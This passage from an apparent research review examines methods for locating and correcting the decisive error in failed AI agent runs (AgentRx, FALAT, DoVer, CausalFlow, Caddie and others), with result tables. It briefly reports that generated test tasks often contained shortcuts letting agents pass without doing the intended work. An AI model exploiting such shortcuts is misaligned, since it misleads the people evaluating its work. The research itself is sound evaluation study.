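Zheng and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on, to see whether a model could use this signal when answering. Some heads tended to focus on the decisive step, while others strongly influenced the answer. The researchers then shifted the attention of the second group towards the step the first group favoured. Step accuracy rose above the best prompting result for every model, although Qwen 7B still reached only 30% on short runs and 11% on long ones.

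So these small models contain information about the decisive step that their answers don't reflect. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model was given none. A probe may also learn what labelled steps tend to look like without learning anything about what caused the failure.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines AFTraj, a test that mixes planted errors with agents' natural failures. A probe on Qwen3-8B located 78% of the planted errors but only 31% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, when prompted, located 55% of the natural ones.

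They found an even stronger clue in Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers made each one by planting an error in a successful run. For one of the agent systems, a word-frequency classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs, even though it read each step in isolation and so couldn't check it against earlier steps. Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't trained on these labels, scored 57%.

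Small models trained on the labels scored almost 100%, apparently because the agent's written reasoning in these runs stopped at the error, which gave away its location. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after that point, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of the untrained models they tested fell by at most 9. Who&When contains natural failures, so its probes can't rely on this clue, but they may rely on others.

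The finding implies little about large models. Probing needs access to activations, which outsiders don't have for the commercial models in the retest. The best probe also did worse than the best commercial model's written answers, by about three runs in each set. Large models may have a similar gap between activations and answers, or they may have closed it by getting better at answering.

Step labels are expensive, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SOAP, that avoids them. It starts with runs known only to have failed. Even in a failed run most steps are ordinary, so the main patterns in the activations describe ordinary steps. SOAP gives a step a high score $S$ if its activations fit a selected band of these patterns poorly.

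On its own, this score tends to pick steps that are too late. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover, which look worse than the click itself. SOAP therefore passes part of the later steps' scores back to the steps they drew on:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\, S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ measures the model's attention to step $i$ when it processes step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the later evidence gets. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the right step in 48% of the short Who&When runs and 34% of the long ones. The best prompting method on the same model reached 40% and 22%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used some labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, but SOAP never trains on them, so the signal in the activations is less likely to be something a probe learned from the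 labels.

### Making the reviewer check before it chooses

Another approach leaves the model unchanged but changes how it works through the log. Barke and colleagues' AgentRx first writes rules that the run should obey. Some come from the tool descriptions and the company's policy, and others from what has happened so far in the run. Each rule specifies when it applies and what test the step must pass. A program checks the rules it can, and a language model checks the rest. A judge then reads the run together with a list of violations and the evidence for each. In one shopping run, for example, the agent reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx recounted them from the tool's response and logged the mismatch.

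Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs and used GPT-5 as the judge.

| Failed runs | Median length | Right step, judge alone | Right step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 retail runs from *τ-bench* | 36 steps | 30% | 43% |
| 42 runs of Flash, which handles cloud incidents | 3 steps | 80% | 83% |
| 44 Magentic-One runs | 33 steps | 33% | 36% |
| 45 runs from nine other task areas | 10 steps | 52% | 62% |

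The paper's headline improvement of 75% is relative, and compares AgentRx with an adaptation of Zhang and colleagues' method. Compared with the same judge without the extra evidence, AgentRx gains between 2 and 13 percentage points. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because each score in the last column is the best of several configurations. On Flash, the best configuration used a checklist of questions about failure types and no list of violations. A review costs $0.18 in the cheaper version, which writes all the rules at once, and $0.05 with the judge alone.

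A list of violations can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if a PDF had downloaded when it had not. Most of the evidence concerned a safety filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51, and the judge identified the filter as the cause. The judge could make a similar mistake in the flight example. The natural rule forbids using the flight-changing tool on a basic economy ticket, and the agent breaks it at step 5. Catching the offer at step 3 requires a rule about what the agent tells customers, which is harder to write and to check.

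*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this confusion of causes with symptoms. The model first describes how the task should be done and what could go wrong, using the question, the team's roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. It doesn't yet see the steps in between, so the agent's mistaken reasoning can't shape its expectations. It then summarises the log at several levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.

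The next stage traces how those steps depend on one another. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, repeat it, ignore it or introduce a new error. The method drops suspected steps whose effects never reach the final answer. For up to three of the remaining steps, the model judges whether correcting the step would have produced the right answer. It then compares the step it selects with the neighbouring steps. The model makes all of these judgements without rerunning any steps.

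With the best model for each set, FALAT found the right step in 46% of the short Who&When runs and 29% of the long ones. CHIEF, an earlier method that reconstructs a graph of causes, found it in 37% and 10% with the same two models. Removing the layered summary lowered FALAT's accuracy by 10 points on short runs and 5 on long ones, and removing the labels for how steps depend on each other lowered it by 5 and 3. Describing the expected solution in advance helped on short runs but made no difference to step accuracy on long ones.

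In the retest, the newer commercial models did better than this with plain prompting, scoring 52% and 39%. The two results don't cover the same runs, and FALAT used other models, including the small GPT-5.4 Mini. Rafi and colleagues took their plain-prompting scores from earlier work on different models, so it isn't clear how much of FALAT's accuracy comes from the search. It also isn't clear whether the strongest reviewers would gain anything from the search.

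### Runs with several errors

Asking for one decisive step suits runs with one serious mistake, but the 44 Magentic-One runs that Barke and colleagues labelled contain 295 failures, an average of almost seven per run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a reviewer can locate every error in a log and identify which of about twenty types it belongs to. Its 148 logs contain 841 labelled errors, almost six per log. Most of the logs come from an agent team doing open-ended research, and the rest from an agent fixing software bugs.

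The logs average about 290,000 tokens for the research tasks and 620,000 for the software tasks. The software logs were too long for three of the eight models tested in 2025. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of 18% of errors on research tasks and 5% on software tasks. It scored 55% for location alone on research tasks, so it often found an error but misclassified it. Nearly every model failed completely at recognising when an agent had lost track of earlier context or instructions.

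*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) later tried a stricter procedure, in which a reviewer called Sauron has to prove its claims. One model searches the log with short queries and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate check opens the source and rejects the claim if the source doesn't support it. Only accepted claims can justify a verdict. On Deshpande and colleagues' logs, Sauron was better at identifying the types of error, at locating errors and at doing both together than the test's own judge and an earlier tool-using reviewer called Gandalf. All three ran on the same model, so the gain comes from the procedure.

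Scores on this test are hard to compare across papers. To score how well a reviewer locates errors, Sanayei and colleagues measure recall (the share of labelled errors that the reviewer found), while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) measures precision (the share of reported errors that match a label).

A complete list of errors also doesn't show which one made the run fail. In one labelled error, an agent printed the first 20 characters of a file listing instead of the first 20 entries. That might be useful to know when improving the agent, but probably not when deciding where to restart the run.

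### When the cause isn't in the transcript

All these methods assume that the log contains the cause. In the flight example it does, but agents that write software often send commands to a shell, and each command passes through several layers of software before it reaches the intended program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* that these layers sometimes change the command. For instance, an agent may write `console.log("test")`, but the program receives `console.log(test)` and fails. The transcript then contains the correct command and an error message that makes the command look wrong.

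To see what input a program received, Yang, Li and colleagues replaced it with a harmless one that reports its input. They then used the original program's parser to decide whether the meaning had changed. They applied this method to 47,828 commands that two coding agents had run on Windows during ordinary work. Of the 426 commands that ended in a Bash or Python parsing error, 306 had been valid until something altered them on the way, while the agent had made the mistake in 84.

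They then tested language models as judges on 102 failures whose causes they had established from human labels and, in some cases, evidence from execution. In 56 of these, the fault arose in the execution path, between the agent's call and its execution. Given the whole record at once with Zhang and colleagues' prompt, Qwen2.5-72B attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model and none to the execution path. Given the record step by step, it attributed 29 of the 56 to the path, but also 20 of the other 46, so its answers were hardly better than guesses. The direct check of what arrived correctly identified 54 of the 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

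The sample was chosen to cover different kinds of failure, so 56 in 102 isn't the rate to expect in practice. Commands were also altered much less often on Linux, where four common harnesses delivered all 1,779 tested commands unchanged. The judge was a model from 2024, and a stronger one might notice that the error message shows a command without its quotation marks and suspect that something had removed them.

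Often, though, there is no error message. Of 663 commands in which the software had merged pairs of backslashes, 535 ran the wrong action without reporting an error. Even a capable reviewer may find no evidence in the transcript of what went wrong. The formal definition doesn't help either, because the agent took no mistaken action that could be corrected.

Yang, Li and colleagues repeated failed benchmark tasks with exactly the same actions, but repaired the delivery of commands. With this repair, 137 of the 173 tasks in which a command had changed in transit succeeded, compared with none of the 187 in which every command had arrived intact. This confirmed that faulty delivery had caused those 137 failures. A reviewer working from the transcript would probably have told the agent to rewrite a command that was already right. To do better, it would need a log of what the program received.

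## Do the reviewer's proposed corrections work?

Yang, Li and colleagues confirmed their diagnosis of faulty delivery by repairing the delivery and repeating the same actions. Few diagnoses are tested this way. A reviewer that blames step 3 is claiming that a different step 3 would have changed the outcome, which can't be confirmed from the log because that run never took place.

Replay can test a proposed correction by inserting it at the blamed step and letting the agent continue. In the flight example, a replay from step 3 with the good review's advice should end with a cancelled ticket and a new booking, while a replay from step 5 with the bad review's advice would still fail.

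### Editing a failed run and letting it continue

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated this test for teams of agents. Their method has four stages:

1. A model splits the log into trials. A trial begins when the team makes or revises its plan and lasts until the next revision.
2. For each trial, the model names the agent and step that it thinks caused the failure, with a reason.
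3. The model turns this hypothesis into an edit, which changes either the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator to one of the specialists.
4. The software reloads the saved state from just before that step, inserts the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times per edit, because the outcome can vary.

In one run, the team had to find a picture in NASA's astronomy archive from the first week of August 2015. The web-browsing agent scrolled through the archive and kept missing the right dates. DoVer replaced the scrolling with a keyword search limited to that week, and the team then found the answer.

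Ma and colleagues tested the method on two frameworks, using web research questions from the GAIA and AssistantBench collections for Magentic-One and school mathematics problems for AG2. GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the edits.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Edits tested | Re-runs that succeeded | Hypotheses confirmed | Hypotheses refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
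| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, all at the easiest level | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| Mathematics problems (AG2) | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The paper reports that DoVer turns 18–28% of failed trials into successes in the first framework and 49% in the second, where each trial is one re-run of a failed run after an edit. A failed GAIA run from Who&When typically received four edits, each re-run three times, so the share of failed runs that DoVer rescued at least once could be quite different. The mathematics figure also leaves out 73 failed runs for which DoVer produced no edit. A model sometimes wrongly concludes that a failed run contains no mistake.

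The reviewer also had the reference answer when it diagnosed the failure and when it wrote the edit, though it was instructed to keep the answer out of the edit. Corrections from a reviewer without the reference answer would probably work less well.

A hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the team carried out the edit in at least two re-runs but got hardly any closer to the answer. The tests confirmed or refuted between 29% and 59% of the hypotheses. In one refuted case, the reviewer blamed the browsing agent for failing to find a file the agent had already opened. When told to open the file, the agent did so, but the run still failed.

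Refutation is the weaker of the two verdicts, because a correct diagnosis with a poor correction would also fail. Most of the inconclusive cases provide little evidence about the diagnosis, since the agents often couldn't carry out the edit. In one case, the edit was an instruction for the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and fixed the handling of PDFs, DoVer's edits solved three GAIA tasks that had been inconclusive.

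### Would the run have succeeded anyway?

Language models vary from one attempt to the next, so a failed run may succeed on a second try with no help at all. A fair test of a correction therefore needs a control. The closest one is a replay from the same step without the edit. Write $e$ for the edit and $h_t$ for the record up to step $t$. The benefit of the edit is

$$U_t(e) = P(R = 1 \mid h_t, e) - P(R = 1 \mid h_t).$$

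This is the same kind of subtraction that Mohammadi used to separate detection from suspicion.

DoVer's tests had no such control. Ma and colleagues did try two other methods on the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. One had the model criticise and rewrite its final answer, and the other passed the criticism to the team of agents for one more round. Neither method rescued any of the runs. But neither restarted the run or went back to an earlier step, so the result shows only that criticism at the end came too late.

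The control matters most for the mathematics result. The agents solved 2,186 of the 2,400 problems on their first attempt, so many of the 214 failures may have been slips that a second attempt would avoid. Another reason for caution is that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, did fairly well when it replaced GPT-4o as reviewer. On the GAIA tasks from Who&When, 11.3% of re-runs after its edits succeeded, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4o. Good edits may be easy to write, or some of those runs may have succeeded after any edit.

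In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared retrying failed agent runs with repairing them. They collected 536 failed runs from three agent systems working on web tasks, then gave each failure up to three fresh attempts. The agents either simply started again, first reflected on their failed answer, or first received guidance from a separate critic that had reviewed the answer. The best of these three methods rescued 37 runs (6.9%). Making one edit at a suspicious step and replaying the run from there rescued 108 (20.2%).

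This is the best evidence here that a targeted correction does more than give the agent another chance. The comparison also favored the retries, which had three attempts while the edit had only one. However, a full restart discards the sound early steps that a replay keeps, so some of the edit's advantage may come from keeping them. The critic reviewed only the failed output and couldn't point to the step where the run went wrong, which helps explain its poor results.

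Luan and colleagues also found that only 68% of plain restarts of the agent reproduced the original failure, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Since so few restarts succeeded, most of the other 32% must have failed in a new way. So if the diagnosed error disappears after a reviewer gives advice, that doesn't show that the advice worked.

*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentDebug, which looks for the root error behind a chain of later ones. It sorts errors by the part of the agent they come from, such as memory, planning or action, and gives the agent targeted feedback for a complete new attempt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues report task success up to 26% higher. How much of that gain is due to the feedback depends on how often the agent would succeed in the same number of attempts without it.

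### Doubtful labels

Before building DoVer, Ma and colleagues re-examined the human labels in Who&When, the test set behind many of the scores for finding the decisive step. They judged the label uncertain in 14 of 29 failed GAIA runs, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own possible point of failure. In five, the blame was hard to divide between two agents. For example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step.

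GPT-5 named the labelled step in 7% of attempts on the 14 uncertain runs and 53% on the other 15. GPT-4o scored 24% and 44%. The newer model agreed with the labels more often than the older one where they looked sound and less often where they looked doubtful, as one would expect if some of the labels are wrong. But the samples are small, and the second set of judgements is only one more team's opinion.

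The 53% may also overstate GPT-5's ability. In five of the 15 runs with sound labels, the labelled step is one where a content filter blocked the model and caused an error, which is much easier to spot than a mistake in reasoning.

Some of the low scores from 2025 occurred because the logs didn't number their steps, and GPT-4o sometimes named a step that didn't exist. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy from 6% to 21% on the long runs and from 15% to 40% on the short ones.

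Ma and colleagues couldn't test the original labels by replay, because the published logs contain only the agents' messages, not the saved states needed to restart a run. They had to run the tasks again and collect new failures.

### Several edits can rescue the same run

Replay also raises a problem for the idea of a single decisive error, because editing a step that wasn't a mistake can rescue a run. In the flight example, looking up the reservation at step 1 was not a mistake, yet the run would probably succeed if someone edited that step so that the agent also noted that it must read the fare rules before offering anything. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by considering only mistaken actions, but someone then has to judge which actions were mistaken, and replay can't determine that.

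Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, did without an initial diagnosis. Their method goes through a failed run and tries to replace each step in turn. A model writes up to three small corrections $s_i'^{(k)}$ for step $i$, and everything after that step is worked out again. The step counts as responsible if any of the corrections turns the failure into a success:

$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k}\; \mathbb{1}\!\left[R\big(\tau[i \leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}]\big) = 1\right].$$

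If several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words. The score records whether any correction worked, so it depends on the model's skill at writing corrections as well as on the step itself.

In a follow-up with 100 failed mathematics runs and five proposed corrections per step, 615 of 825 steps, an average of more than six per run, had at least two corrections that worked. In the main test, most repaired runs had only one or two responsible steps, so the number of steps found responsible seems to depend heavily on how many corrections the method tries and how it checks them.

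CausalFlow repaired 43% of failed runs overall, but its main weakness is how it checked those repairs. It re-ran the later steps only for the programming problems. For the other tasks, a model estimated whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The table compares CausalFlow with two methods in which a model criticises its own answer and writes a new one.

| Tasks | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection | How CausalFlow checked a repair |
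|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 52% | 3% | 21% | Model's estimate |
| Programming | 41% | 80% | 56% | Ran the program against tests |
| Hard web questions | 22% | 17% | 17% | Model's estimate |
| Medical web questions | 44% | 4% | 7% | Model's estimate |

In the one setting with a real test, rewriting the whole answer worked about twice as often as correcting a step. The comparison on web questions was also uneven, because the two rival methods couldn't search beyond the pages already collected. In mathematics, CausalFlow's agent had to record its reasoning in a fixed format, which lowered its initial accuracy from 88% to 75%. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88%, no better than letting the model answer freely.

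Bonagiri and colleagues checked some of the estimates by hand. Of the repairs they could judge, 91% were genuine on hard web questions and 86% on medical questions. But the model that wrote the corrections had seen the right answer. When the model was not shown the answer, the share of corrections that worked on hard web questions fell from 63% to 41%. The share rose slightly on programming problems, probably because the tests already showed what a correct program had to do.

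A replay can point to the wrong step. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) altered a fact in the documents that an agent retrieved at a known step, then let the agent continue. They compared four ways of finding that step, all with access to the right answer. In 51 failures where the fault was at the second step, a simple rule that blamed the earliest step whose documents contained too few words of the answer never found it. A model that read the log found it 49% of the time. Repairing one step's documents and leaving the others unchanged located the fault 59% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model's result. Repairing a step and having the agent replay all the later ones located it only 14% of the time.

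The likely reason is that rerunning from step 1 also replaces step 2, which removes the planted fault and makes step 1 look like the cause. Testing the earliest steps first makes this worse. DoVer and CausalFlow have the same problem whenever the steps after an edit are actually rerun, because the agent may avoid any of its later mistakes the second time.

Estimating the chance of success from each point in the run gives a fuller picture than a single yes or no. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call this chance the prefix value:

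$$V(h_t) = P(R = 1 \mid h_t).$$

A large fall in $V$ after a step suggests the step did damage, while a steady value suggests an odd-looking step was harmless. $V$ is also the baseline to subtract when measuring the benefit of an edit. Shen and colleagues restarted two coding agents from points inside 47 and 60 failed runs and compared the results with the first mistakes named by four leading models. Models from different developers agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest models also reported mistakes in most of the successful runs they read (8 of 10 and 10 of 10). Those may have been real mistakes that the agents later repaired, but correcting them would not have changed the outcome.

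### When the run can't be repeated

Luan and colleagues' software restarts the agent and gives it the recorded result of each model or tool call made before the edit, stopping if the agent makes a different request. Calls after the edit are live, so replay works only if the outside world is also back in its earlier state. The software can show the flight agent an unchanged reservation, but if the airline has already altered the ticket, the next live call will return the altered one. An email can't be unsent, and a web page may have changed since the first run.

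Even in a simulator, the agent's software has to save enough at each step to restore that step later. Ma and colleagues needed about a thousand lines of code and a few days to add this to AG2, and their mathematics agents had no external environment to restore.

One alternative is to compare the reviewer's advice with that of an expert known to be right. Li and Zhong (2025), in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, did this in grid games, text-based worlds and a robot-arm simulation, where a program could find or closely approximate the best action. They asked language models for different kinds of feedback on situations in these environments. The results below are for DeepSeek R1, the strongest text model they tested.

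| Environment | Is this action the best one? | Which of two actions is better? | What is the best action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past a cliff | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Crossing four rooms | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Household tasks in text | 76% | 83% | 83% |
| Crafting tools to find a diamond | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| Lifting an object with a robot arm | 46% | 56% | 0% |

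Guessing would score 50% on choosing between two actions but far less on naming the best one, since the crafting game alone has 201 actions. R1's 78% on naming the best action in that game is therefore impressive, while its 56% on choosing between two robot arm actions is little better than chance. When asked how to adjust a given arm movement, R1 was right only 7% of the time. Models that saw a picture of the arm chose the better of two actions up to 82% of the time, but still never named the best one.

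Weaker models showed a clearer gap between judging an action and proposing a better one. In the key-and-door game, Llama 3.1 70B judged 75% of actions correctly but named the best action only 44% of the time. R1 had no such gap in that game. Without the rules, R1 found the best move past the cliff in 58% of positions, compared with 100% when it had a full description. Even with the full description, it sometimes called a good move wrong in other forms of feedback, on the grounds that the agent should keep well away from the edge.

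These scores don't show whether an agent would do better with the advice. An action can be second best and still lead to success. In most of the environments, the situations also came from an expert's runs, whereas a reviewer of a failed run has to help an agent that may already be in trouble. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, particularly with the robot arm.

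### Does the supposed cause produce the failure again?

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds new tasks that should provoke the same mistake as the original run, which it leaves unchanged. For each failure, a model records what the agent did wrong, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done. The model then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change things such as the subject, the data or the file format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a model judges whether the mistake recurs.

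An explanation counts as describing the agent's general behaviour if there are at least three siblings and the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them. Of the 119 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested, only 20 met this standard. In 26 cases the mistake recurred less often, in 48 it never recurred, and 25 had too few siblings to judge. The standard is fairly lenient, because a sibling counts even if the mistake recurs in only one of several attempts at it.

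When a mistake doesn't recur in a sibling task, the explanation may be wrong. It may also be right but specific to the original task, or the sibling may not reproduce the condition that mattered. Good tests are hard to build. In 1,451 rounds of construction, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

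For the flight agent, sibling tasks might involve a hotel rate that customers can't change or a concert ticket that they can't transfer. If the agent again made an offer before reading the rules, "open the rules first" would be worth adding to its permanent instructions. If it didn't, the advice might help only on a retry of the original task. But a repeated mistake alone wouldn't show that the advice works. Huang and colleagues tested whether the agents repeated their mistakes, not whether the proposed corrections stopped them. Testing the corrections would require running the same sibling tasks with and without the advice.

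## Does advice during a task help the agent?

Advice during a task can prevent a mistake, but it can also distract an agent that was about to succeed. Caddie, a method by Polezhaev and colleagues, trains a second, small model to write advice that helps the agent succeed, and leaves the agent's own model unchanged. The small model is trained on what happens to the run after it gives advice.

### Training a reviewer on how the run ends

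Caddie repeats five steps:

1. The agent starts a task, and the software pauses it at a random step $k$ (between 1 and 10 on question-answering tasks).
2. The reviewer reads the record so far and writes $G$ different critiques, each with a short analysis and advice on what to do next. The main experiments used 16.
3. The software makes a copy of the paused run for each critique, adds the critique to the record and lets the agent continue to the end.
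4. Each critique earns the average final reward $R_i$ of its $N$ continuations. The main experiments used one continuation, so a critique earned 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed.
5. Training makes critiques that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of the push depends on the critique's advantage, where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards:

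$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R\big(\tau^{(i,n)}\big), \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Suppose the software pauses the flight run after step 2, before the agent has offered anything, and the reviewer writes four critiques.

| Critique | How the run ends | $R_i$ | $\hat A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fare rules before you offer anything | Ticket cancelled, new one booked | 1 | +1.73 |
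| Tell the customer about the $35 difference | Forbidden change | 0 | −0.58 |
| Check the payment card before you change the flight | Forbidden change | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reopen the reservation afterwards to confirm the change | Forbidden change | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first critique gets $0.75/0.43$ and each of the others $-0.25/0.43$. Nobody has to label step 3 as the decisive error or write an example critique. If all four runs had ended the same way, the software would discard the group and draw another, because there would be nothing to learn from it.

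With one continuation per critique, bad advice sometimes earns a reward by luck. This seems to average out, because using five continuations made training steadier but gave similar final results. A more basic limitation is that Caddie compares critiques with each other rather than with no advice, so if all four made the agent worse, the least harmful would still earn a positive score. Polezhaev and colleagues tried subtracting the success rate of continuations without advice. That version did better early in training and worse later, but they tracked it on only 20 tasks.

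*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), which is slightly older than Caddie, also rewards an advisor for the success of the model it advises. Caddie's main addition is to start all the critiques in a group from the same point in the same run, so the difficulty of the task can't explain why one did better than another. This requires the software to restore that point 16 times.

### What the trained reviewer achieved

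The main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. The agent searched 20 supplied passages and could ask the reviewer for advice up to three times. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the reviewer with one agent, Qwen3-4B, and then paired it with three larger agents. They also tested two untrained reviewers guided only by a prompt: the same 4-billion-parameter model before training and the much larger Kimi K3.

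| Agent | No advice | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Untrained Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Training more than doubled the small agent's success rate, and the same reviewer raised every larger agent's rate by 9 to 13 points. A separate reviewer trained on a text-based household game raised success in that game from 24% to 50%. The gains were smaller when agents had to search Wikipedia to answer the MuSiQue questions. The small agent improved from 10% to 21%, but two of the larger ones gained less than a point.

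With Caddie's advice, the 4B agent beat Kimi K3 working alone. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it appears, because Kimi K3 also scored below the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The test accepted only answers that matched a reference almost word for word and limited each run to 8,192 tokens. An agent that searched too long or answered in a full sentence would fail even if it had found the right fact. The reviewer may have learned, in part, how to get an agent to stop in time and answer briefly.

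Training the small agent directly on the task worked slightly better than giving it advice, with a success rate of 49.7%. A new reviewer trained with this improved agent then raised its success rate to 63.6%, while the reviewer trained with the original agent raised it only to 51.7%. What counts as good advice on these questions therefore seems to depend partly on the agent receiving it.

### The harm from untrained reviewers

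Kimi K3 fell from 38.6% to 30.2% when another copy of itself acted as its advisor. The advisor can't have been too weak to help, since a trained reviewer a small fraction of its size helped the same agent. In the table, both untrained reviewers helped the two weaker agents and hurt the two stronger ones.

A likely reason is that agents fail in different ways. On DeepDive, a set of web research questions, Polezhaev and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from advice to search further. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from advice to answer. The prompt for the MuSiQue reviewers asked them to advise "what information or relation to seek next". An untrained reviewer that follows this instruction will advise every agent to search again, which is wrong for an agent that already searches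 too much. Training can teach the reviewer to depart from the instruction.

The same reviewer can also help an agent on one task and harm it on a similar one. The next table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on tasks that Caddie was not trained on, including retail and airline support from τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark used in the flight example.

| Reviewer | Web research | Retail | Airline |
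|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 50.3% | 74.4% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 46.1% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 41.8% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Agent-RRM | 48.4% | 44.1% | 49.4% |
| Caddie, trained with supplied passages | 44.5% | 59.1% | 75.6% |
| Caddie, trained with Wikipedia | 49.8% | 58.1% | 78.1% |

Kimi K3's advice raised retail success by 9 percentage points and lowered airline success by 12. The airline test has only 20 tasks, each attempted eight times, so the drop amounts to 19 of 160 runs and could come from a few tasks. Advice from trained reviewers can also hurt the agent. Agent-RRM, a reviewer trained on another model's critiques of agents' work, lowered the agent's success on airline tasks by 25 points, and one of the two Caddie reviewers made the agent's results worse on web research.

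Polezhaev and colleagues published several pairs of runs to show what goes wrong. In one, a customer wanted a refund to the card used for the order, a Mastercard, but the untrained Qwen3-4B told the agent to refund a Visa. In another, the model led the agent to change an item before the delivery address, and changing the item locked the address. On a research question, the agent had already found the right paper, but the model asked for further checks on an author's affiliation, and the agent used up its budget without answering.

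The airline example for Kimi K3 is less convincing. The customer wanted the cheapest route, and Kimi K3 told the agent to book a $216 itinerary without asking for further confirmation, although one for $207 existed. In the matching run with Caddie, the agent booked the $207 itinerary, but it had found that itinerary before asking for advice, so the reviewer can't be credited with finding it.

In a different design, much of the harm came from false alarms, in which the reviewer rejected correct actions. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer checks every action before the software carries it out and sends rejected ones back for revision. A Qwen3-32B agent completed 31.7% of customer-service tasks alone, but only 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as a reviewer, without training for that role, and 17.9% with Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the correct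 actions it checked. Two small reviewers trained on labelled actions rejected only 15% to 18% of correct actions and caught about as many faulty ones as GPT-4.1 did. Average success with these reviewers was about the same as for the agent alone, but the chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts rose from 11.5% to 15.9% with one and 19.5% with the other.

Advice from an untrained reviewer can help or hurt. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) let a reviewer comment before each of the agent's responses or stay silent. When the advisor was the same model as the agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on a test of tool use rose from 57.8% to 59.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 54.9% to 60.4%, but on telecom support Gemini's score fell from 91.5% to 83.6% and Claude's from 92.7% to 87.7%. Advice from an untrained Qwen3-8B made both agents slightly worse on the tool-use test, while advice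 from a trained one raised Gemini's score to 67.8% and Claude's to 63.1%.

After an imperfect run, a model proposed better advice for particular steps. Correcting advice is pointless if the agent would have done the same thing anyway, so the reviewer learned mainly from steps where its original advice had made a clear difference to how predictable the agent's response was. Training on the same number of randomly chosen steps gave only 62.9% and 60.6%.

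### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

The telecom results are what one would expect if advice sometimes rescues a failing run and sometimes spoils a sound one. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has few runs to rescue and many to spoil. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, put this into a formula. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without a reviewer, $r$ the share of those that the reviewer's intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. Then

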